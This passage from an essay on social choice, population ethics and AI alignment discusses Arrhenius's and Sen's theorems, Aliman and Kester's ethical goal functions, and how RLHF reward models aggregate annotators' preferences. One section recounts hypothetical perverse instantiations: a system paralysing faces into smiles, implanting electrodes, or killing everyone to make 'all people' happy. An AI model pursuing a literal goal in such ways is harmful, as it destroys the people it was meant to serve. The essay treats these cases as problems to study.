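In both cases, conditions that are attractive individually produce a cyclic ranking when combined, and adding up welfare avoids the cycle by violating one of them. The violated condition is minimal liberalism for Prude and Lewd, and Quality for the four populations, where the sum ranks D above A.

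Every link in Sen's cycle is strict, so he doesn't need transitivity. In the simple population theorem, only the link between C and D has to be strict, so a ranking that isn't transitive could treat the other links as ties. Arrhenius rules out these ties in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (2022) by strengthening the other conditions from "at least as good" to "better". He then needs to assume only that any set of populations contains one that isn't worse than any other, which is very close to Sen's requirement that there always be a best state to choose.

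### Accepting an unwelcome conclusion

A total utilitarian can accept the Repugnant Conclusion, keep the other three conditions and have a complete ranking without cycles. The theorem gives no reason to think this is the wrong choice, just as Sen's doesn't show whether to give up rights or unanimity. Arrhenius found the arguments for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion unsatisfactory, but its defenders can say the same about the arguments for giving up any of the other conditions. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, ask whether the Repugnant Conclusion should matter much for theory or public policy.

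Eckersley objects that people disagree about these questions, and that disagreement is a good reason not to let a software company settle them alone. But designing a system not to rank A and D also means taking a position that many people reject, including total utilitarians and those who find the Repugnant Conclusion absurd.

We also need a reason to leave some links open and not others. Parfit suggested that two populations may be only imprecisely comparable when one has more welfare and the other has more of the best things in life, such as art and deep friendships. Arrhenius replied that a life can contain the best things and still have very low welfare overall, for example if sixty splendid years are followed by twenty of horrible suffering. The drab lives in D could be like this, in which case quality and quantity would not conflict in the way Parfit supposed.

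Arrhenius acknowledged in 2000 that a conflict between liberty and welfare would be a better reason for leaving two populations unranked. But such a conflict doesn't remove the impossibility, because we can restrict the comparison to populations that differ only in welfare.

### How an undecided system should act

Even if leaving some comparisons open is justified, a system must eventually choose what to do. Eckersley suggested it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the open options as equally good, look for an action that is clearly better, or do research to settle the question. He thought none of these was ideal, but some would be workable in particular applications.

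Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that incomplete rankings only postpone the trade-off. When the system acts, it must weigh the conflicting values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. Asking is still an improvement when difficult decisions are rare, as they may be in medicine.

Arrhenius's 2022 paper shows that the paradox can also arise for actions, without any ranking of populations. Suppose someone can bring about any of the four populations in the table. Choosing C would be wrong, since D has the same number of people, all better off. If C is wrong, B seems wrong too, because it has more inequality and less total welfare than C. If B is wrong, so is A, whose people are all worse off than the million best-off people in B. And if A is wrong, surely D, with 101 million drab lives, is wrong as well.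 Every option is then wrong, although Arrhenius thinks a plausible morality must always leave at least one permissible action. A system that doesn't rank A against the rest still has to reject one of these steps when it chooses.

It can also drift. Suppose a system that treats unranked options as equally acceptable is planning a future settlement, and its current plan is A. It may switch to B, because it doesn't rank A and B, then to C, which it considers at least as good as B, and finally to D, which it considers better than C. It has never switched to a plan that it ranks below the previous one, but it has replaced a million excellent lives with 101 million drab ones. To prevent this, it could refuse any plan that it doesn't rank at least as high as the one it began with. But then it would keep whichever of A and D it began with.

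## Aliman and Kester's reply: utility that depends on the evaluator's mental state

Eckersley responded to the population theorems by making an AI system's objectives uncertain. Aliman and Kester instead kept a definite utility function and changed what it depends on. They want society to write such a function explicitly for its AI systems, and they call it an ethical goal function. They developed the idea in three papers in 2019. In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, they accepted that the impossibility theorems are sound but denied that they rule out ethical goal functions. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* describes the ethical framework behind the functions, and *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment* gives formulas for building them.

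### Goals that a system takes literally

Perverse instantiation happens when a system achieves a goal as stated, but in a way that the people who set it would hate. Aliman and Kester start from other writers' examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that paralyses our faces into constant smiles when told to make us smile, and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains when told to make us happy. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagined a system that makes "all people" happy by killing everyone, since nobody is then unhappy.

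Aliman and Kester see two mistakes in such cases, one of which is a badly chosen goal. Psychologists have broader measures than happiness, such as PERMA, which covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Someone with a paralysed face would score badly on most of these. But even with a better measure, a system that must make all people flourish could still kill everyone, or carry out a secret genocide until only a few people remain, who know nothing about it and all flourish.

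The other mistake is what Aliman and Kester call the perspectival fallacy of utility assignment. Designers score possible futures as if they were remote observers, counting only the well-being of whoever is alive in each future. They then call some of the results "perverse". That judgment expresses how they feel about those futures now, but their utility function leaves those feelings out.

A simpler explanation of the two genocide examples is that a goal about "all people" is easier to achieve when there are fewer people. Adding up well-being would remove the incentive to kill, because killing billions of flourishing people would greatly reduce the total. But total well-being leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, where Aliman and Kester find the same fallacy. In their example, population A has about 10 billion people with very high welfare, and population Z has about 10 trillion whose lives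 are barely acceptable. Most people would rank A higher even if Z has more total welfare, but the total doesn't include their reaction to Z.

They also imagined a society, Z₀, that is already about as large and as badly off as Z. Its members might find it repugnant to prefer a policy that leads to A, because most of them might have to die out or be victims of genocide. Aliman and Kester concluded that how people judge a population depends on their own situation and on how that population would come about.

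### From outcomes to transitions

In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester took a principle from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They inferred that a utility function can respect people's ethical intuitions only if it is a model of those intuitions. They also treated this as a security problem. An attacker who knows what people care about could search for cases that the function scores wrongly, and anything the function leaves out makes this easier.

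Aliman and Kester used psychology to decide what the utility function should include. According to Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act more strongly the more they perceive an intentional agent harming a vulnerable "patient", the person on the receiving end. Moral judgements therefore depend on the agent, the action, the patient and the perceiver. Aliman and Kester also drew on the view, from research by the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others, that the brain constructs every mental state from bodily sensations, sensations from the outside world and past experience, so that every moral judgement involves feeling.

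A classical utilitarian function has the form U(s′), where s′ is the outcome of an action. Aliman and Kester replaced it with Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the starting state, a is the action and x is the person judging. This function scores a whole transition, so a small population could score well if it results from people choosing to have fewer children and terribly if it results from genocide. Reward functions of the form R(s, a, s′) are already common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The unusual feature is the evaluator, x, whose mental state enters through this formula:

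Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

Suppose x watches a film of the transition. Bₓ stands for the sensations from x's body, Pₓ for x's past experience, and Eₓ for what x senses in the surroundings. The function mₓ maps these and the transition to x's mental state, and vₓ maps that mental state to a number on a cardinal scale. Aliman and Kester say only that vₓ should be scientifically determined and chosen by x. Someone who watches a film of the secret genocide would presumably be horrified and give it a very low score, however well the survivors are doing.

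### One function for a whole society

People can't watch a film of every possible transition, so Aliman and Kester proposed an approximation in four steps. A society first agrees on how it will later check whether the function works, for example by tracking public satisfaction with the AI system. It then agrees on a list of measurable factors that matter, which may be emotional, cultural, social or legal. Each person builds a personal utility function from the factors they care about. Finally, the society adds up the personal functions:

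U_Total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a cluster of related factors, such as several measures of air pollution. The function fᵢⁿ describes how person n values different levels of that cluster, and it might rise in a straight line or level off. The weight wᵢⁿ is how important the cluster is to person n, and each person's weights add up to 1. Aliman and Kester compare this to voting, with each person dividing one vote among the things they care about. People have to agree on the list of factors, the method of adding and the later check, but not on the weights. A representative group of experts could also write the function on society's behalf.

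This approximation is much more practical than the original formula, but it loses some of what motivated the proposal. A transition's score now comes from weights that a person chose in advance, not from their overall reaction to it, though emotional responses can be among the measured factors.

Before a system goes into use, people could experience simulated transitions as films, audio stories or virtual reality while researchers measure how pleasant or unpleasant they feel at each moment. Aliman and Kester add these measurements up over the simulation and across people. The method is meant to correct for people's poor predictions of how future events will make them feel. After deployment, society applies the check it agreed on at the start. It also updates the utility function at regular intervals, much as it holds elections, because people's experiences and opinions change.

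The simulated scores can be misleading. If someone's pleasure is 5 throughout a ten-minute film and 4 throughout a twenty-minute one, adding the scores for each minute gives 50 and 80, so the less pleasant film scores higher because it is longer. Using films of equal length would solve this problem, but a pleasant film may still show the wrong choice. Watching a doctor tell a patient about a fatal illness may be more distressing than watching the doctor lie, even for viewers who think the doctor should tell the truth.

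The medium can also change people's judgements. *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) compared text, images and 3D video and found that immersive formats encourage people to focus on outcomes. Virtual reality may therefore encourage the outcome-based thinking that Aliman and Kester wanted to move beyond.

### A first ethical goal function for cars

Neither *Augmented Utilitarianism* nor *Requisite Variety* reports any experiments, but Kester later co-authored an experimental study. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked people at a Dutch university, mostly students, what an automated vehicle should do in dangerous situations. After attention checks, they had 2,088 choices from 87 participants. Each choice was between two actions, with the option of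 rejecting both. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, legality, environmental damage, how responsible the victim was for the situation, and how much of a full life the victim had already lived.

Gros and colleagues estimated the weights that best explained the choices. The model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices on average in data left out of the estimation. Picking one of the two actions at random would be right at most half the time.

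The function also has a first stage, which always chooses the action in the less serious of two categories of physical harm, so the weights matter only when both actions fall in the same category. Gros and colleagues based this rule on a pilot study. Participants in the main experiment never had to choose between the categories, so their answers don't test the rule.

The experiment shows that researchers can estimate a rough ethical goal function from real choices. But it produced one set of weights for everyone in each kind of scenario, instead of adding up personal functions, and it didn't include the evaluators' mental states. We can also learn little from it about Arrhenius's theorem, because the car's choices don't determine how many people will be born or how well they will live.

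### Does Arrhenius's theorem still apply?

According to Aliman and Kester, the theorem doesn't apply to population rankings that take the evaluators' mental states into account. They cite the preemptive simulations paper for the demonstration and illustrate the point with A, Z and Z₀.

Aliman and Kester are right that their function isn't the kind of ranking that Arrhenius discussed in 2000. He defined a welfarist axiology as a single ordering of all logically possible populations based only on people's welfare. Their function's ranking changes with the evaluator and the starting point, so it isn't a single ordering. People today can prefer A to Z while the members of Z₀ prefer Z to A without contradiction, because different people are judging different transitions.

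However, the example of Z₀ doesn't show that the theorem fails. The members of Z₀ object to dying out or being killed, and someone can share that objection while still thinking A is the better population. Aliman and Kester also note that the impossibility result affects deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules instead of outcomes. Considering the action is therefore not enough to avoid the result.

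A system that uses an ethical goal function uses that of particular evaluators at a particular time, and it acts from a particular starting state. Suppose a society is choosing between four plans for settling an empty planet, which lead to the four populations from Thomas's proof. A has a million excellent lives. In B, those million people are slightly better off, and there are another 100 million people whose lives are barely worth living. C and D each have 101 million drab lives, which are slightly better in D.

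The function gives each plan a number, so it ranks the four populations completely and without cycles. The four conditions of the simple population theorem together require a cycle, so the function must violate at least one of them. Ignoring welfare doesn't help, because if all four plans have the same score, D no longer ranks above C.

### When other things are equal

Eckersley ends each of the four conditions with "other things being equal", which might seem to protect a function that depends on more than welfare. Arrhenius explains that the phrase means the populations are roughly equal in every respect that matters except welfare. Thomas notes that the qualification is needed because other facts about a population may also affect how good it is.

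The qualification protects Aliman and Kester's function when transitions differ in important ways. If society can reach A only through genocide, ranking A below D doesn't violate Quality. But the qualification doesn't protect the function in the settlement case, because nobody has to die or move under any of the plans. We can also suppose that the same officials would approve each plan in the same way and that the settlers would be equally free under each. The only relevant differences are then who would exist and how well off they would be, so the conditions apply.

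Aliman and Kester could reply that other things are never equal, because people react differently when they imagine A and D. But these reactions are responses to the difference in welfare, not another difference between the plans. People's revulsion at ranking D above A is also the main reason to accept Quality. If such reactions made other things unequal, the conditions would never apply.

Aliman and Kester assume that the evaluator's bodily sensations, experience and surroundings stay the same while the evaluator assigns utilities, and their formula scores each transition by itself, so a plan's score doesn't depend on the alternative. The theorem would be easier to avoid if it did, so that D could have one score when compared with A and another when compared with C.

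Another possible defence is that Aliman and Kester present augmented utilitarianism as a way to work out what a society should want an AI system to do, if that society wants to maximize expected utility by its own definition, rather than as a theory of what is right. A utility function used for this purpose doesn't have to reflect which population is really better. But it does have to match people's judgements, and no set of scores can match the judgements of someone who accepts all four conditions.

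A function for a whole society can fail even if every member is consistent. Suppose three evaluators each reject a different condition:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice | Condition rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | D | C | B | A | Quality |
| Evaluator 2 | A | D | C | B | Dominance Addition |
| Evaluator 3 | B | A | D | C | Inequality Aversion |

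All three evaluators prefer D to C. Two prefer C to B, two prefer B to A, and two prefer A to D. This is Condorcet's voting cycle again, so any total score must go against most of the evaluators on at least one pair. Aliman and Kester wanted a function that doesn't violate the ethical intuitions of most people in a society, but no such function exists for this society. Real opinions may be distributed differently, but the formula doesn't ensure that they are.

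Many systems will never have to choose between populations like these. The theorem causes no trouble for them in practice because their choices are limited, not because their utility functions depend on mental states.

### Updating the function

In a later paper, *Moral programming* (2022), Aliman and Kester described augmented utilitarianism as an empty scaffold that users can fill with their own moral views about the perceiver, agent, action and patient. They said it avoids the impossibility theorems by using utility functions that people can keep updating and that cover periods of time instead of single moments.

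Neither feature changes the argument about the settlement. If we add up utility over time, each plan still gets one number. Updating the function may change the numbers next year, but this year's decision depends on the current ones. Aliman and Kester also list a weighted sum of ethical theories among the options that avoid the theorems. Such a sum ranks every pair of outcomes, so Eckersley's argument applies to it too.

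Their case for updating rests more on human fallibility. They argue that any method of controlling AI should be easy to revise because we could always be wrong about morality. They are wary of giving a system probabilities for different moral views and letting it decide, which they compare to throwing dice. They prefer that the system ask a person, who may change their mind or think of a new option. This is a good reason for flexibility. Someone who dislikes all four settlement plans can look for a fifth, and the theorem doesn't rule out a better one.

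Regular updates also don't give future people a say before decisions that affect them are made. Eckersley worried that systems that learn from existing people's preferences might lead to a "dictatorship of the present". The same concern applies to an ethical goal function, because almost everyone affected by the settlement would be born after the vote.

### Prude and Lewd as evaluators

Neither *Augmented Utilitarianism* nor *Requisite Variety* cites Sen, and Aliman and Kester didn't offer their proposal as an answer to the liberal paradox. The proposal is still worth testing against Sen's theorem because an ethical goal function would have to handle people who disagree about each other's private lives.

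Suppose an AI system controls the only copy of the novel. It can give the book to nobody (n), to Prude (p) or to Lewd (l). The relevant factors are whether Prude reads it and whether Lewd reads it. Let each person's score for a factor be 1 if it turns out as they want and 0 otherwise. Prude wants neither of them to read the book, and gives a weight of 0.4 to Prude's reading and 0.6 to Lewd's. Lewd wants both of them to read it, and gives 0.4 to Lewd's reading and 0.6 to Prude's. Their utilities fit the rankings in Sen's story:

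| | n | p | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lewd | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| U_Total | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The system gives the book to Prude, even though Prude has a right not to read it. U_Total also ranks n above l, contrary to Lewd's right. Other weights that fit the story give the same order, as did relative utilitarianism.

Like other utility sums, U_Total satisfies the Pareto condition, so by Sen's theorem it can't make two people decisive at every profile. It can't make even one person decisive. Lewd can put a weight of at most 1 on reading the book, so two strangers who put all their weight on preventing it will outvote Lewd.

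Describing the options as transitions doesn't avoid Sen's result. All three transitions start from the same state, and we can replace "Prude reads the book" with "the system gives Prude the book, and Prude reads it". Sen's proof needs only three options that people can rank in any order. Thinking about the transitions might change some people's preferences. For example, Lewd might enjoy the idea of Prude reading the book but dislike a machine pressing it on Prude. That would remove the conflict at one preference profile, but people could still have the original preferences about transitions.

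The proposal could even make the conflict worse, because it gives so much weight to emotion and perceived harm. If Prude thinks the novel will corrupt Lewd, Prude will see anyone who gives Lewd the book as harming a vulnerable person. Aliman and Kester want the function to capture reactions like Prude's moral disgust, but their formula has no way to mark that disgust as a reaction to something that is Lewd's business.

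Society couldn't solve this by leaving Lewd's reading off the list of factors, because then Lewd couldn't give it any weight either. It would need a further rule that lets Lewd but not Prude use that factor. That rule would protect Lewd's choice, but the function would no longer reflect all of Prude's preferences, so p could lose to l even though both people prefer p.

### Legal limits and personal systems

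Aliman and Kester allow society to impose legal rules as constraints on the function. Suppose the law forbids the system from giving people books they don't want or withholding available books from people who want them. The system must then give the book to Lewd, not Prude. This respects both people's rights, but both would have preferred p. The solution resembles Nozick's, in which rights rule out some options before society ranks the rest.

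This is a consistent way to protect private choices, and it may be the best one available to Aliman and Kester. But the protection comes from the law rather than the utility function, and the result violates the Pareto condition. The rights are also only as secure as the process for changing the law. If legislators keep rules based on what would raise U_Total, Prude's and Lewd's feelings about each other's reading count again.

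Aliman and Kester also allow a legal rule to be either a constraint or just another factor, and the choice matters. In the function that Gros and colleagues estimated, legality is a factor. For situations with little or no physical harm, a severe violation of the law by the car had a weight of −0.99, while high environmental damage had −1.00. A car following these weights would be almost indifferent between the two. That may be acceptable for a traffic rule, but if a right is treated this way, other people's interests override it whenever enough is at stake for them.

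In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester also suggest letting each user adjust their own system in small-scale uses. For large public uses, they want the law to limit the system where feasible. If Prude and Lewd each have a reading assistant that follows only its owner's utility function, nobody has to add up their utilities. Lewd's assistant finds a copy of the novel and Prude's doesn't. This protects private choices better than U_Total does, but it leaves Prude and Lewd in the prisoner's dilemma, since both would still prefer that only Prude read it.

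### Hoping that people will come to agree

Aliman and Kester also hope that moral disagreement will shrink. They imagine a stable society in which everyone has high well-being and AI systems place the highest value on promoting it. People would then have more similar experiences and surroundings, so their moral judgements might become more alike. Over time, this society could move towards one in which everyone acts according to everyone's ethical intuitions.

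They present this only as a possibility and give no evidence that happier people agree more about morality. Reducing the variety of people's moral views would also be a questionable aim for an AI system, especially to anyone who values privacy because it lets people live in ways that others dislike.

If everyone came to rank all social states the same way, Sen's conflict would disappear, because society could adopt the shared ranking. But partial agreement can create the conflict. Suppose Lewd at first cares most about reading the book and ranks the states l, p, n. Prude ranks them n, p, l, so they disagree about every pair, and society can respect both rights by ranking them l, n, p. If Lewd then comes to agree with Prude that it would be better for Prude to read the book than for Lewd to read it, they agree about one pair and the paradox appears. It would help if they agreed to leave each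 other's reading alone, which is the kind of agreement Sen hoped for in 1970.

Agreement helps even less with the population problem. If everyone shares the four intuitions about A, B, C and D, each evaluator faces the same conflict, and no amount of agreement removes it.

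## Sen's theorem and the training of language models

Aliman and Kester want a society to write its utility function explicitly. Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually infer a scoring function from people's choices between outputs instead. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### From comparisons to scores

An annotator sees a prompt with two possible outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. In the standard version, the scores predict how often annotators will prefer output y to output z:

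Probability of preferring y to z = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Here r(y) is the score of y. Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for y predicts that 73% of choices will favour it. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

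This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. But when people really want different things, fitting one set of scores combines their conflicting preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that the procedure is then a social choice rule, whether or not the developers think of it as one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences.

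Scores are numbers, so they can't form a cycle, and Sen's theorem therefore applies if annotators can have any preferences. No method of turning their rankings into scores can always both satisfy the Pareto condition and make two annotators decisive. The lack of cycles is also why Eckersley thought that learning values from people would not avoid the population theorems.

### Mishra's argument

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF. He gave each annotator a "protected domain" of pairs of outputs over which that person's preference should prevail. He concluded from Sen's theorem that a system cannot be aligned with everyone in this way.

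His example has two annotators, A and B, and three outputs about a political party:

1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. The party's agenda is complicated and fits neither description.

Mishra's example does not show a conflict between respect for individual preferences and the Pareto condition. A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences requires ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. The only preference A and B share is for 3 over 1, so the Pareto condition requires only that 3 rank above 1. The social ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies both requirements and the Pareto condition.

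Sen's cycle appears if B instead ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. If A is decisive over 1 and 3, then 3 ranks above 1. If B is decisive over 2 and 3, then 2 ranks above 3. Both now prefer 1 to 2, which completes the cycle. This change corrects the mistake but makes the example less natural. Mishra's B wants to deny that the party is fascist, whereas the new B would most like the system to call it fascist and least like a noncommittal answer, perhaps because B hates evasive chatbots.

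The formal theorem Mishra states is correct, but his wider claim, that any system built with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", doesn't follow from it. If all users had the same preferences, one system could suit them all. Even when they disagree, a rule could copy one person's ranking, which would satisfy the Pareto condition and never be misaligned with that person. With two people and three outputs, Sen's conditions conflict at only 2 of the 36 profiles of strict rankings. Every user may well dislike something about a chatbot, but ordinary conflicts between users' preferences are enough to explain that.

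Mishra recommends building models that are narrowly aligned with particular groups. Sen's theorem still applies within such a group, because its proof needs only two people. Narrow alignment can still help in practice if members of a group have more similar preferences, or care less about controlling one another.

He also recommends that companies disclose how they combine annotators' preferences, and his argument for this is stronger. In one of his examples, 30% of annotators rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first choices. But if we eliminate output 3, which has the fewest, and hold a runoff, output 1 wins with 55%. Two companies could therefore hire the same annotators but train their models to give different answers, because they combined the rankings differently.

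### What reward learning does with Prude and Lewd

Halpern and colleagues describe standard reward learning in an idealized case where developers know what share of the population prefers each output in every pair, and the reward model can give each output any score. The best-fitting scores then rank outputs by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer an output to a randomly drawn alternative.

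This is because, at the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. If an output won more often than predicted, raising its score would improve the fit. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the outputs with the highest actual win rates have the highest scores.

Suppose Prude and Lewd are the annotators for a library's chatbot, which must decide who gets the only copy of the novel. Prude still ranks the answers n (nobody), p (Prude), l (Lewd), and Lewd ranks them p, l, n. Borda scores come from the earlier rule that gave two points for a first place and one for a second:

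| | Prude's points | Lewd's points | Total | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.76 |
| n | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| l | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.76 |

As before, this ranking satisfies the Pareto condition but overrides both people's rights.

The next stage of training can turn a small lead into near certainty. In the idealized case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly developers optimize, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the chatbot starts by giving all three answers equally often, this raises the probability of p to 59% when β = 1 and to 98% when β = 5.

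Sen's theorem implies that no ranking can meet all of his conditions at this profile. But reward learning can override a right even when the conditions are compatible. In Mishra's original example, the ranking 2, 3, 1 met every condition, yet the Borda totals are 3 for output 3, 2 for output 2 and 1 for output 1. The reward model therefore ranks output 3, the noncommittal answer, first, which overrides B's right.

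This happens because pooled comparisons don't show whose matter is at stake. Suppose only n and l are possible. If Prude wants n and Lewd wants l, the annotators split evenly, and they still do if the two exchange preferences. Lewd's right requires l in the first case and n in the second, but the pooled data are identical, so the scores must be too.

A rule is anonymous if exchanging two people's rankings never changes the result. The argument shows that no anonymous rule can make even one person decisive, whether or not it respects unanimity. Mishra considers equal treatment of annotators a democratic norm, so his norm conflicts with rights even without Sen's theorem.

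### Duplicates and lotteries

Borda scores also depend on which outputs developers include, and language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the library's chatbot has three wordings for "nobody gets the book", and Prude and Lewd rank these wordings in the same order. There are now five outputs, so a first place is worth four points. The best wording of n gets four points from Prude and two from Lewd, while p gets one from Prude and four from Lewd. n therefore wins by 6 to 5, and Prude no longer gets the book, solely because of the added wordings.

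Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs with many near-duplicates. It makes the scores much less sensitive to paraphrases, but it doesn't make anyone decisive in Sen's sense, and developers still have to decide when two outputs count as similar.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticizes standard RLHF because it can go against a majority. Suppose three people rank three outputs B, R, G and two people rank them R, G, B. Most people put B first, but RLHF can favor R because it has 7 Borda points and B has 6. The paper's alternative is a maximal lottery, which gives each output a probability. If we draw one output from this lottery and another from any other lottery, then on average at least as many people prefer the first output as prefer the second.

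For Prude and Lewd, the maximal lotteries are p alone, n alone and any mixture of the two, so none of them ever selects l. Drawing p overrides Prude's right and drawing n overrides Lewd's, so the lottery only determines whose right is overridden.

### When a reward model overrides everyone

Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so that they can score outputs that no annotator has seen. As a result, the scores of different outputs can't all be set independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this restriction can make a model violate even the Pareto condition when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

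Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an example with only one annotator. We can think of its two features as accuracy and politeness. Suppose the annotator gives politeness twice the weight of accuracy and compares three outputs:

| Output | Accuracy | Politeness | Annotator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
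| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The annotator prefers a to c and c to b. Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts almost all the weight on accuracy, because scoring a far above the others improves the fit in two comparisons, while b and c are nearly identical. The model then gives c a score of about −0.01 and b a score of exactly 0, so it ranks b above c although the only annotator prefers c. The annotator's own weights, scaled to meet this constraint, would have ranked all three outputs correctly.

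When several annotators disagree, no explicit limit is necessary. Large leads fit one side's choices better and the other side's worse, so the disagreement also keeps the weights small.

A more flexible model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the Pareto condition can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable bounds on the weights. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network used in language models. These results show that the condition can fail for some set of comparisons, but not that such failures are common.

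They also found that the condition holds again for weighted sums if the comparisons cover all directions in the space of features evenly and the two outputs are the same distance apart in every comparison. The best fit then never contradicts a unanimous preference, though it can still go against a consistent majority. Perfectly balanced data is hard to collect, but developers can get closer to it by choosing and reweighting their comparisons.

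Hollender and Kraiczy think the Pareto condition matters most when the "voters" are principles instead of people, as in constitutional AI, where a written list of principles guides the comparisons. Many human annotators will rarely all agree, but one output will often be better than another by every principle on a short list. A reward model that violates the condition could then score an output higher even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

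### The price of enforcing unanimity

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, ask how much a reward model must change to satisfy unanimous and majority preferences. They allow each output's score to be adjusted separately by an amount called slack. Suppose outputs a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted score can only rank them c, b, a or the reverse. Using a weight of 1 and adding a slack of 1.001 to b's score gives the ranking b, c, a.

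The total slack measures how far the required ranking is from any ranking the features can express. But developers have no adjustment for an output that nobody has compared, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a method that penalizes the weighted score itself whenever it orders a required pair wrongly or by too small a margin.

They tested it on data in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a discussion topic. With 500 topics at a time, an ordinary reward model with a weighted score contradicted 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. The total slack was only about 0.0025, but they had also required only a very small lead in each comparison. The percentages come from the comparisons used to fit the scores, so they don't show how well the method works on new statements.

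Nasipuri and colleagues don't consider individual rights, but we could add a right to their list of requirements. At the profile in Sen's story, the scores would then have to satisfy r(n) > r(p), r(p) > r(l) and r(l) > r(n). These inequalities form a cycle, so no scores can satisfy all three. Slack can correct for features that are too simple, but it can't remove the cycle.

Their method resolves cycles of majority preferences by dropping some majority requirements while keeping every unanimous one. If we treated rights like majority requirements, Prude or Lewd would lose a right. Sen objected to Gibbard's system because there, too, unanimous preferences always overrode rights. A designer could instead protect the rights and drop the unanimous preference, but would have to do so deliberately, because the accidental Pareto failures of ordinary reward models don't protect anyone's private choices.

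### When a user could have a right to an output

It isn't obvious that anyone should have rights over outputs. In Mishra's formal argument, annotators hold these rights, but they usually judge outputs meant for other people and have no clear claim to decide what those people read.

A user has a better claim to decide how a chatbot answers their own questions. Parikh suggests giving each person in a model a separate "world" that the person can change without affecting anyone else's. The colour of your bathroom belongs to your world, and so might a reply that only you will read. Mishra's example of a private preference is a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to use language the student considers racist. The chatbot can respect this without changing its answers to anyone else.

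A single reward model can serve every student, because it scores an output together with its prompt, and the prompt can include what the user wants. The model can score a chaste story higher for Prude and an explicit one higher for Lewd. Training one language model therefore doesn't require giving everyone the same answer, though Mishra's argument assumes that everyone must share a ranking of the same outputs.

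Giving each user a separate answer doesn't remove the paradox if users care what others receive. Suppose Prude and Lewd can each get an explicit story from the chatbot, and they have the same preferences as in the example with two copies of the novel. If each decides about their own story, only Lewd gets one, though both would prefer that only Prude got one. Personalization therefore respects their rights but violates the Pareto condition, as game forms did.

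People can also have good reasons to care about the answers other users get. If a chatbot tells a burglar how to disable your alarm, your objection isn't meddlesome. The political example is similar, because what a chatbot tells millions of people about a party can affect an election, so the answer isn't any single user's private matter. Whether a party is fascist is also partly a factual question, which preferences can't settle. Rights over outputs are most plausible for matters such as tone, reading level and private fiction.

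### Personalized and pluralistic models

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues compare the choice between one AI system and several to a group choosing a restaurant. If people disagree strongly, they can split up and each go somewhere they like. But having several AI systems can divide people unnecessarily, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. Having several also isn't always possible, as when a government needs one system for all its citizens.

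Halpern and colleagues survey several ways to represent disagreement. Developers can train a reward model for each group of similar annotators, show users a range of answers, or choose among several models at random. They can also personalize further by describing each user's preferences as a mixture of shared components and estimating that mixture from a handful of the user's choices.

A fully personalized chatbot comes close to making users decisive over their own answers, but the other methods may not. If developers put Lewd in a group that mostly dislikes explicit fiction, a chatbot trained with the group's reward model may still give Lewd the wrong kind of story. Personalization can also narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, so some researchers want to limit it. Such limits may be wise, but they override users' preferences about their own answers, and none of the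 surveyed methods includes a rule for when that is acceptable.

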